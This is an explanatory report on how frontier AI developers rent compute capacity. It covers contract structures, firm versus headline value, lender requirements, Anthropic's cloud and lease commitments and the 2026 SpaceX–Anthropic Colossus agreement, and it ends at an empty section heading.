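# Compute Rental Contracts and Control over Frontier AI Capacity

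## What is rented compute, and why does control of it matter?

Rented compute is processing capacity for artificial intelligence that one company owns and another pays to use. A few companies, including Google, Amazon and Meta, are large enough to own the machines they need. Most other developers buy access from a cloud company (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The main reason is cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, cost $12.9 billion to build and equip (*Colossus 1*). It belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose AI subsidiary SpaceXAI develops the Grok models. Since about June 2026, a competitor, Anthropic, has rented all of its capacity for its Claude models, under an agreement that either side can end on ninety days' notice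 from early 2027.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up nearly all of a neural network's computation. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chipmakers first designed to draw images. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are alternatives. Data center operators connect thousands of these chips into a cluster that can work on one job.

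Developers use a cluster mainly for training and inference. Training produces the model. The chips process enormous amounts of text and other data in batches, and after each batch the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Inference means running the finished model each time someone sends it a request.

The two jobs make different demands on the connections between chips. A frontier model and its training data are too big for any single chip, so software splits the training across thousands of them. At every step, each chip computes its share of the adjustment to the model. The chips must then exchange results before the next step can begin, so one slow connection delays them all. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster may have parts in different places, but say developers usually keep the chips together in one large data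 center because of communication overhead.

Inference is easier to split across sites than training, because one user's request does not depend on another's. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy of a model of the time took "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Serving a popular model still takes thousands, but the developer can place copies at several sites and send each request to whichever has room. A developer that loses a site can therefore replace its inference capacity piece by piece, if chips are available, whereas a large training run needs another cluster of similar size.

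The same chips can usually handle both training and inference, and developers move them between the two. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, puts the share used to serve customers at no more than 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. This is quite different from Sastry and colleagues' 2024 account, in which inference took most of the world's AI compute, although some of Anthropic's internal use is also inference.

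### Five ways to hold capacity

"Renting" covers several arrangements, and they differ in who could stop the developer from using the chips tomorrow morning.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | The developer | The developer | Nobody on the supply side, apart from whoever provides the building and the power |
| Leasing the equipment | A leasing company | The developer, or a firm that runs the site for it | The leasing company after a default; physically, whoever runs the site |
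| Contracting for a dedicated cluster | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Reserving cloud capacity | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Buying by the hour | The provider | The provider | The provider, with little or no notice |

The last column combines physical ability with contractual permission. A provider that holds the chips can always physically disconnect a customer, but whether it may do so without owing damages depends on the contract, and the bottom three rows differ on this point.

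SpaceX owns compute and has also become a provider. The company reports in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it is training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, its second cluster, while selling "select compute capacity" to others. An owner that also sells capacity decides how much to keep for its own models.

Leasing separates ownership of chips from their use. Anthropic has five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom for TPU-based equipment, at about $161.2 billion in rent, and neither side can cancel them except on default, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. The legal owner can be a company created for the deal. In a $63 billion deal of October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic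 discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. To house leased chips, Anthropic has a strategy that it calls "Anthropic Direct", in which outside firms operate dedicated facilities on its behalf, so the firm with physical control of the machines is neither their owner nor their user. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains the strategy as a way to separate commitments for buildings from commitments for hardware.

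In a dedicated cluster, the customer has exclusive use of an identified set of chips. Colossus 1 is the clearest example, since SpaceXAI owns all the chips and Anthropic uses all of them. A contract's title doesn't reliably show whether it covers a dedicated cluster. SpaceX calls these deals "Cloud Services Agreements", which sounds like ordinary cloud service.

A customer that reserves cloud capacity commits to buying a certain volume. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and must pay the difference if it uses less. It can leave only if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it. Google owns the machines throughout. Hourly purchase is the loosest arrangement, because the customer pays only for the time it uses and neither side commits to future purchases or supply. Developers use such short-term capacity to supplement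 their long-term supply. Anthropic buys it when demand exceeds that supply, and Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that short-term capacity "typically carries a higher cost per unit".

### Why governments and researchers look at compute

Compute governance is the use of control over processing capacity to influence who develops AI and how. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for it. First, compute strongly affects what a model can do. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers paying for larger clusters. Second, they argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because of four properties.

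Frontier compute is detectable because the clusters are industrial sites with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues calculate that even 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw over 25 megawatts before cooling, and Colossus 1 has an estimated 340 megawatts. Epoch AI used satellite images, gas turbine permits and company statements to date that site's growth, and needed no special permission. Some data centers could still be hidden underground or inside other industrial buildings.

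Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, for example by disconnecting the chips from the network. A chip does a limited amount of work per second, so one user's job displaces another's. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm or a leaked model for almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original.

Compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. Nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team. The supply chain for compute is also concentrated. A handful of companies dominate the design of advanced chips, the machines that print them and the factories that make them, so a government has few points to monitor.

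Sastry and colleagues conclude from these properties that a government could see who is building what, steer capacity toward some uses or users, and enforce rules by withholding capacity. They acknowledge that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, that better algorithms lower the amount needed for a given ability, and that some specialized models could be dangerous with very little compute.

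### What renting changes

All four properties belong to the hardware. Finding the hardware also identifies the developer if the developer owns its chips, but not if it rents them, because the owner of rented chips doesn't decide what they compute.

Outsiders can see little of who controls rented compute, as Colossus 1 shows. Between February and June 2026, use of the whole cluster passed from one frontier developer to another. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site is dated 15 June, and Epoch AI noted no major changes since February. A register of chip owners would also have missed the transfer, because SpaceX owned the chips throughout. Outsiders know about it because Anthropic announced it.

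Renting also makes a developer's total capacity harder to count, because it has to be added up across many providers. The chips at any one site are still as easy to count as before. Anthropic's prospectus names deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and the newer cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, in addition to the Broadcom leases. Each has its own start and end dates, so a figure for the capacity Anthropic can use applies only to a particular month.

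Renting may, however, make it easier to cut a developer off from compute. If a developer owns its chips, it would have to shut them down itself, or a government would have to act against it directly. A developer that rents depends on a provider that can end its access and has a commercial reason to know who it is. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) builds on this point and proposes that providers act as intermediaries for regulators by keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, restricting their access.

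But the provider can also use this power for its own purposes, including ones unrelated to safety or the law. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply it and compete with it, and the company warned in its prospectus that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also listed the risk that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

### How much training fits into ninety days

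How much this matters depends partly on what a developer could do with a large rented cluster before it has to leave. A standard formula, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out in nearly the same form, gives an estimate:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's peak speed is the speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilization is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves, typically 30 to 50% in large distributed training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Chips fall short of peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and for results from other chips.

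Colossus 1 has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). If all of them are H100s, which run at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and utilization is 40%, the cluster performs 220,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which a since-revoked 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government, would take about 13 days. Ninety days would yield about 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for nearly seven such runs in sequence or one run nearly seven times as large.

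The result moves with the assumptions, though not by an order of magnitude:

| Assumption | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 220,000 H100s at 40% utilization | 13.2 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |
| The same chips at 30% | 17.5 | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |
| The same chips at 50% | 10.5 | 8.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 276,000 H100-equivalents at 40% | 10.5 | 8.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 150,000 H100s at 40% | 19.3 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |

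The fourth row is there because the site holds more than one type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that it has a mix of H100s, H200s and the faster B200s, together equivalent to about 276,000 H100s.

All of these figures are idealized because they assume that the whole site runs as one training cluster for ninety days, without failures or time lost moving data in and out. A real site may mix chip types that do not work well together on a single job, and its network may not connect every chip at full speed. The fifth row reflects the largest job that Epoch AI's page records at Colossus 1, a February 2025 report of "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", when the site had about 200,000. It is also unclear whether Anthropic trains there at all. It announced the deal alongside the end of its five-hour usage caps for most paying subscribers, which suggests that it wanted at least part of the capacity for inference.

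## What do contracts for large GPU clusters say?

Developers that rent large GPU clusters usually commit for several years, and most can leave early only if the provider breaks the contract. A ninety-day exit is rare in a contract of this size. Outsiders know the terms mainly from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and companies black out many prices and dates before they file. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips), has filed redacted agreements with OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic describes its deals in the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing.

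### Delivery, fees and minimum spending

Large contracts tend to combine a master services agreement, which sets rules for every purchase, with order forms, which each set the quantity, price and dates of one purchase. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers a "bare metal" service, in which the provider rents whole machines to one customer. Under CoreWeave's agreement with Meta, Meta's affiliates can order under the same rules, and on-demand use also counts as an order.

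Providers usually deliver a large cluster in tranches, blocks of chips that they build, power and hand over one after another. During this ramp-up the customer pays less than the full fee. According to Tom's Hardware, Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Lambda and Anthropic can each end $34.9 billion of their deal, worth about $41.3 billion, if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility in time.

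A provider that delivers late may still keep the contract. In 2025 an outside developer fell behind on a data center for CoreWeave, which had to lower its revenue forecast for the year. Fortune (2025) reported that the customer agreed to later delivery and expiry dates, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value.

Rental prices depend heavily on contract length. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, put a one-year rental of Nvidia's GB300 chip at $6.75 an hour in its first year, compared with about $4.00 an hour at a fixed six-year price. By mid-2026 only a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and they sometimes demanded the entire contract value in advance. A customer that prepays risks having to recover its money from a provider that has failed.

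Two kinds of clause oblige a customer to pay for capacity it doesn't use. A take-or-pay clause requires the customer to pay for its reserved chips even if they sit idle. A minimum-spend clause sets a total for the whole term, and the customer owes any shortfall as a "true-up". Mint's *Explained* describes a minimum-spend clause in Anthropic's contract with Amazon, which sets the total at $110 billion through April 2036. If Anthropic had spent only $100 billion by then, it would owe Amazon another $10 billion.

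### Permitted uses, service levels and transfer

Providers also limit what customers may do with the chips. A guide from the law firm Mayer Brown for companies buying AI businesses, *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), lists restrictions on training data, model weights, benchmarking, security testing and certain AI uses. Limits on security testing could affect a developer that wants to test its own models' hacking ability. The guide advises buyers to check what usage data the provider can see.

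Service levels state how well the cluster must work, such as the share of time it must be available. CoreWeave's customers can ask for new features, and if CoreWeave declines one as impractical, the two sides must meet within ten days to look for an alternative. CoreWeave must still meet the specifications and service levels in the meantime, according to the clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Service Features Clause in Contracts*.

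The usual remedy for poor service is a service credit, a discount on the bill. Mayer Brown warns customers that credits may be inadequate if reserved capacity never arrives. Lenders worry that credits may be too large. In Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), Patrice Navarro, a partner at the firm, says that credits and penalties "can quietly erode" what looks like a solid take-or-pay commitment. Both concerns can be right, because a 10% credit does little for a developer that has lost a month of training, but across a whole cluster it may remove much of the provider's profit.

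Assignment clauses govern whether a customer can transfer its contract to someone else. Many require the provider's written consent, and many treat a takeover of the customer as an assignment, so a company that buys an AI developer can't count on getting the developer's compute. A provider with sole discretion can refuse or ask for concessions. Some contracts bar transfer to the provider's competitors. According to Mayer Brown, the buyer in an unapproved takeover can lose the reserved capacity or the discount, and some contracts let the provider demand all the remaining minimum spend at once.

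### How a contract ends

Anthropic can leave its contracts with Amazon and Google only after an "uncured material breach", a serious failure that the provider doesn't fix. This protects a customer whose provider never delivers, but it is little help to one that simply wants to leave, because the two sides can argue for months about whether a failure was serious enough.

A termination-for-convenience clause lets a party end the contract even if the other side has not breached it. Some contracts impose an early termination fee for doing so, which can make a short notice period much less useful than it looks. *GPUaaS*, an overview of GPU rental by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists such fees among the points that customers and providers negotiate.

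When the contract ends, the provider no longer has to give the customer access and can use the machines for someone else. The customer needs to have copied out its data by then, though cloud contracts commonly allow a short period for this before the provider deletes any remaining data. The EU's Data Act gives many cloud customers a right to switch providers.

Copying the files to a new provider is usually manageable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could move that in under three minutes, and ten petabytes of training data in about nine days. Adapting the software takes longer if the developer has built it around one provider's chips and network. Mayer Brown says a move may require significant engineering work and temporary arrangements to keep services running.

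### Why a rented cluster is often not a lease

Many contracts for large GPU clusters are service agreements, though people often call them leases. An equipment lease gives the customer possession of the machines, or at least a right to them, while under a service agreement the provider keeps possession and promises that a certain amount of compute will be available. A&O Shearman describes GPU rental as a service in which customers pay for access and don't take physical control of the hardware. Even a customer with exclusive use of every chip in a building may have no right to enter it.

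The difference between leasing machines and buying a service matters most in a dispute. A company with leased machines in its own building can keep running them until the dispute is settled. A service customer whose provider has disconnected it has to go to court, and courts in common-law countries usually award money instead of ordering a company to keep providing a service. The customer may have a good argument for an exception if capacity is scarce. Squire Patton Boggs' *Making GPUs Work For You* notes that the availability of remedies other than money varies between courts and jurisdictions.

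Compensation may fall well short of the loss because providers often cap their liability. Squire Patton Boggs warns that a blanket cap can leave the injured party with significant uncompensated losses. Some customers negotiate step-in rights, which let them take over part of the operation if the provider fails, but they still need access to the site.

The provider's lenders may have a stronger claim on the chips than the customer does. A&O Shearman notes that a lender's security can include the GPUs and the provider's rights under its customer contracts. If the provider defaults, the lender may be able to seize the machines or collect the customer's payments. A customer that has prepaid without security of its own would probably have to claim alongside the other unsecured creditors.

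### Headline value and firm value

Companies often announce a contract's headline value, the sum of all payments if it runs to the end. Firm value counts only what the customer must pay even if someone ends the contract as early as its terms allow:

firm value = payments due up to the earliest exit date + any termination fee

earliest exit date = end of the non-cancelable period + notice period

After the non-cancelable period ends, the earliest exit date is today plus the notice period. A contract without an exit for convenience is firm until its last day, and one with a minimum-spend clause is firm up to the unspent part of the minimum.

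Suppose a customer signs a 36-month contract at $100 million a month, reduced to $40 million in each of the first two months. The contract's headline value is $3.48 billion, whatever its exit terms.

| Exit terms (invented example) | Firm value at signing | Firm value after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No exit for convenience | $3.48 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Minimum spend of 60% of the headline value, no exit | $2.09 billion | $1.01 billion |
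| Exit on three months' notice, after six non-cancelable months | $0.78 billion | $0.3 billion |

The second row is calculated for a customer that used everything in its first year and so has already covered about half of its minimum. In the last row, the firm value after a year stays at $300 million until the final three months, because the exit date moves forward as time passes.

The formula leaves out exits for breach, because nobody can know their dates in advance. It also assumes that the provider delivers and the customer can pay. If the provider has the same exit right, the exit date also limits how much capacity the customer can count on.

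### Why lenders want long contracts

A neocloud typically borrows most of the price of its chips. Lenders advance 70 to 80% of the hardware's value, according to Nishball and colleagues, and look first at the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash a project generates in a period divided by the interest and principal due then. For clusters with a guarantee from Nvidia, banks want a ratio of at least 1.3, especially in the early years.

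A hypothetical loan shows why a customer's right to leave early is a problem for lenders. Suppose a cluster costs $1 billion and a bank lends $750 million of it at 5.9%, repayable in equal annual amounts over five years. Each year's payment is about $178 million, so the cluster must earn about $231 million a year after running costs to cover the payment 1.3 times. Under a five-year take-or-pay contract, the customer can commit to paying enough to provide that income. If the customer can leave on ninety days' notice, only about $57 million of it is certain at any time, less than a third of one year's loan payments.

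The bank could still bet that the provider would find another customer, which in 2026 would often have been a good bet. But repayment would then depend on future rental prices, about which there is little public information. Nishball and colleagues say lenders prefer a contract or guarantee from a hyperscaler (a very large general cloud company such as Microsoft), most often for five years. For other arrangements, they say, the appetite to lend "drops off almost entirely". Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells price data and advice to such lenders, so it has an interest in describing the market as hard to assess, but the interest rates it cites are consistent with its account.

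CoreWeave paid 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta's commitment, while its unsecured five-year bonds yielded about 10%. In SemiAnalysis' model, a neocloud's pre-tax margin falls from 14.8% to 5.4% when its cost of funding rises from 5.62% to 10%. A provider that lets customers leave easily therefore has to charge more, earn less or find the money elsewhere.

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives its average contract length, weighted by value, as five years, up from four a year earlier. One of the company's loan documents uses the code name "Phoenix 1" for one customer's order form and requires a minimum amount of cash on hand each month, between $50 million and $100 million depending on the date. CoreWeave reported a revenue backlog of $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, but that figure includes its own estimates and depends on the company delivering the capacity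 and keeping it available.

### Who can afford to offer short terms

Providers can offer short terms if they don't depend on a lender that wants five years of committed payments. Hyperscalers have paid for most of their AI clusters out of their own cash flow, although Meta and Google have begun to borrow, so they could absorb the loss of a customer more easily than a neocloud. But they may have no reason to offer short contracts, and Amazon's agreement with Anthropic runs for ten years.

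SpaceX has another advantage because it trains its own models and could use returned chips itself. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told investors in October 2026 that new compute deployments were "generating a payback of less than a year" at current prices, according to IBTimes UK. If that is accurate, a customer that stays for about a year covers the cost of the hardware, so SpaceX doesn't need a long commitment. But this is the company's own claim, and the payback depends on prices staying high.

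A neocloud can also borrow against a guarantee from Nvidia. Nvidia has begun to guarantee some providers a minimum income from their GPUs, typically for six years, in return for a share of any revenue above the minimum. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, a customer pays $6.75 per GPU-hour and Nvidia guarantees $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. Because the lender can rely on Nvidia's guarantee, the neocloud can rent to customers for one year or less. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes an earlier deal of this type, a $6.3 billion order under which Nvidia must pay through April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell.

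Squire Patton Boggs expected short terms to spread without such help. The firm compared GPU rental to the market for liquefied natural gas, where sellers once needed rigid take-or-pay contracts to finance their plants, but buyers won break clauses and price reviews as supply grew. Citing a March 2025 analysis, it said customers were already signing shorter contracts. The market seems to have moved the other way since then. CoreWeave's average contract got longer during 2025, and Nishball and colleagues still described short rentals as a seller's market in July 2026. The comparison with gas may fit better once chips are plentiful.

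### What Anthropic has committed to pay

Anthropic cannot terminate most of its largest commitments for convenience. The table gives the latest reported amounts. The cloud minimums come from the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, as listed in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Broadcom rent comes from the public filing of 26 October.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Payable regardless of use? | When Anthropic can leave |
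|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes | After Google's uncured material breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes | After Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Yes, for delivered capacity | After Microsoft's uncured material breach, or for undelivered tranches |
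| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, some from 2026 and more from 2027 | Yes | Only on default |

Together these come to about $437 billion. Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion in the confidential prospectus that Reuters saw in September to $114.5 billion in the October filing. Microsoft's rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion over the same period. Google and other suppliers are due to provide a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, but this is only an estimate, and Sean notes that Anthropic leaves it out of its table of obligations.

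The Broadcom leases are part of Anthropic's effort to hold more capacity directly. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, citing Fortune, reports $125.2 billion in five-year lease payments under the Anthropic Direct strategy. That is $36 billion less than the $161.2 billion Broadcom total. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports an earlier chip lease of about $36 billion, so the $125.2 billion is probably already included in the Broadcom total.

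Lenders to the companies that buy these chips rely partly on Broadcom to limit their losses. In the $63 billion financing of October 2026, Broadcom promised to cover a shortfall of up to about $43 billion if Anthropic stops paying, UA.News reports. Broadcom would pay the difference between 72.5% of the amount outstanding and the equipment's sale price. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, for example, it would owe $9 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to re-lease than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them. Anthropic may cover some of its rent by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes that can convert into shares, so even a non-cancelable payment need not be in cash.

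Leases for data center buildings run much longer than leases for chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a twenty-year Anthropic lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky. The data center company TeraWulf will deliver that capacity in 2027 and 2028. A five-year chip lease would cover only the first quarter of the twenty years.

Anthropic accepts such terms because it expects compute to stay scarce. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that buying too little capacity could send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore plans for low growth, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The near-term bills look manageable, since about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September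 2026 and Sean puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion.

### Why the totals are not like for like

Four different totals for Anthropic's commitments appeared within six weeks:

| Date (2026) | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Deals with six partners, from a confidential prospectus |
| 26 October | Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's estimate, which mixes minimums, ceilings and expected spending |
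| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Compute and infrastructure commitments in the amended prospectus |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations in a further amendment, almost all for compute and infrastructure |

Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said that about 80% of the September total was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Based on the amounts in the report, this share came from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, which accounted for $413.7 billion of the $518 billion. Nearly all the rest consisted of up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, most of which Anthropic could cancel on ninety days' notice, and an expected $20 billion or more for AMD chips.

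The November total can't be compared directly with this one. Anthropic signed or enlarged several deals in between, and the September figure left out Nscale and Lambda. The September figure also covers about a decade, while the November one runs to 2045, with $451.6 billion falling before the end of 2030. Lease totals can also differ depending on whether they include interest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives a similar warning about the September and October figures.

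EconoTimes reports only that some of Anthropic's agreements may require payment for unused capacity, so applying the 80% share to $900.9 billion does not show that Anthropic must pay about $720 billion whatever happens. The gap between the headline value and the amount firmly committed is widest for SpaceX, whose ceiling had risen to $120.5 billion by October despite the ninety-day exit.

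## What did SpaceX agree with Anthropic and Google in 2026?

Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity in SpaceX's Colossus clusters, and Google signed a similar contract in June. SpaceX disclosed the Anthropic terms in June, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and Anthropic published its account in October. Between those two disclosures, SpaceX and Anthropic more than doubled the monthly payment and moved the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027.

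### From the announcement to the June prospectus

Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May without disclosing its price, duration or termination terms. Within the month, it would get all of Colossus 1's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic needed the capacity quickly. Amodei said the same day that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned for ten, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX also said Anthropic was interested in developing several gigawatts of compute in orbit, but an expression of interest doesn't commit either company.

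SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May, in the first public version of its prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online, and either party could terminate the agreement on 90 days' notice. The passage, which Willison reproduces, covers both Colossus 1 and Colossus II and mentions no initial period during which the parties could not terminate. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total that most coverage repeated. The exact total depends on the reduced fee, which SpaceX did not disclose. The 35 full-rate months from July 2026 to May 2029 come to $43.75 billion, and May and June 2026 could add at most another $2.5 billion.

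On 28 May, Musk described a much shorter deal. "This is a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter," he wrote on X, as quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026). He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, took this to mean that SpaceX had agreed to six months rather than several years. On 1 June, Musk again called it a "short-term deal" and said it might end or be renewed at a higher, lower or unchanged price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

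SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that same day, added two details missing in May: the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs, and the right to leave on 90 days' notice began only "after the initial three-month period". The final prospectus of 12 June has the same terms. The roughly 105,000 GPUs beyond those at Colossus 1 were presumably at Colossus II. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, had said the company would add Nvidia's GB200 chips there throughout June. SpaceX also wrote that the arrangement let it move capacity back to its own projects if needed, but it is unclear whether that meant anything beyond the 90-day exit.

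### Do Musk's 180 days match the prospectus?

They match if 180 days is the deal's minimum length, including the notice period. SpaceX gives only the month the agreements began, so the dates below assume 6 May, the day of the announcement.

| Reading | First possible notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| June prospectus: three months, then 90 days' notice | 6 August 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| Musk's post, if the 180 days include the notice | 4 August 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
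| Musk's post, if the notice comes after the 180 days | 2 November 2026 | 31 January 2027 |

With the notice period included, the two accounts differ by two days. But "thereafter" more naturally means that the right to give notice starts after the 180 days, so the deal would last at least nine months. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reads it this way and describes a 180-day base lease followed by a right to cancel.

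The prospectus is better evidence than the post, because lawyers check a prospectus line by line and a company can owe investors damages for errors in it, while Musk was summarizing a contract in a few words. So the nine-month reading is probably wrong. Musk was right, though, that a fixed period came before the exit, and investors who had only the May filing couldn't have known this. The October terms don't help settle the question, because the companies had amended the agreements by then.

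### Why SpaceX did not file the contracts

Reading the contracts would settle the question. US rules require a company listing its shares to attach its material contracts to the prospectus, but they exempt most contracts made in the ordinary course of business. A contract on which the business is "substantially dependent" is not exempt. On 29 May, the day after Musk's post, SEC staff asked SpaceX how it had considered the rule for its Anthropic agreements.

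SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the agreements were ordinary business and that SpaceX didn't depend on them. Their letter, quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), gave two reasons. First, SpaceX said it could easily give the capacity to other customers, because frontier compute was scarce, or use it for its own models. Second, either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", which SpaceX called inconsistent with substantial dependence.

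The claim about other customers held up well at first, since Google signed its contract four days after the letter. The claim about the exit became weaker once the companies agreed that nobody could give notice before January 2027. SpaceX's revenue from the deal also grew. An unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 19.5% of the company's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic, which had overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer. This share doesn't make SpaceX dependent on Anthropic if another customer would pay as much for the same chips, but a replacement is harder to find for a third of the company's revenue than for a single building.

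The letter also helps in valuing the contract. If either side could leave without adverse contractual consequences, the June agreements presumably had no early termination fee.

### What changed by October

SpaceX published little more about the deal after its listing. Its August quarterly report said that either party could end its cloud contracts on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "generally, a number of months", which could mean three months or eight. In its third-quarter report, filed on 22 October, SpaceX reported no material change to this risk and said its cloud contracts typically last three years. As of the end of October, it had not named Anthropic in any filing since the prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

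Four days after SpaceX's report, Anthropic filed its own prospectus with very different numbers. Anthropic and SpaceX's AI subsidiary had signed and amended several agreements between May and October. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. Its payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. One agreement is non-cancelable until January 2027 and another until March 2027. After those dates, either party can cancel on 90 days' written notice.

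The new monthly rate is about two and a half times the June rate. The ceiling had risen by $36 billion since Anthropic's confidential September filing, so the October amendment was probably large. The companies enlarged the deal, although either could have given notice in August if the June terms still applied then.

SpaceX's revenue fits this account. Customer B's share of third-quarter revenue comes to about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month. That is between the June and October rates, as would be expected if delivery were half finished. This evidence is indirect because it depends on Bloomberg's unnamed source having identified the customer correctly.

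The end date is less certain. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that payments at the October rate would reach the $120.5 billion ceiling between late July and early December 2029, depending on the fees during the ramp-up. If the agreements still end in May 2029, as the original ones were due to, between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion of that ceiling would go unspent. Either the companies extended the term, or the "up to" figure is billions of dollars more than they would pay.

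Anthropic kept the same terms in its amended prospectus of 10 November. The next day, an account on X posted what it called a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which said the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Infobae reports that neither company confirmed the summary. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. An end in mid-2027 would fit the exit dates in the prospectus, but the account could have taken the date from there. Infobae reported in mid-November that there was no news of a cancellation notice. After Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, IBTimes UK still described the October terms as current.

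### How much of the money is firm

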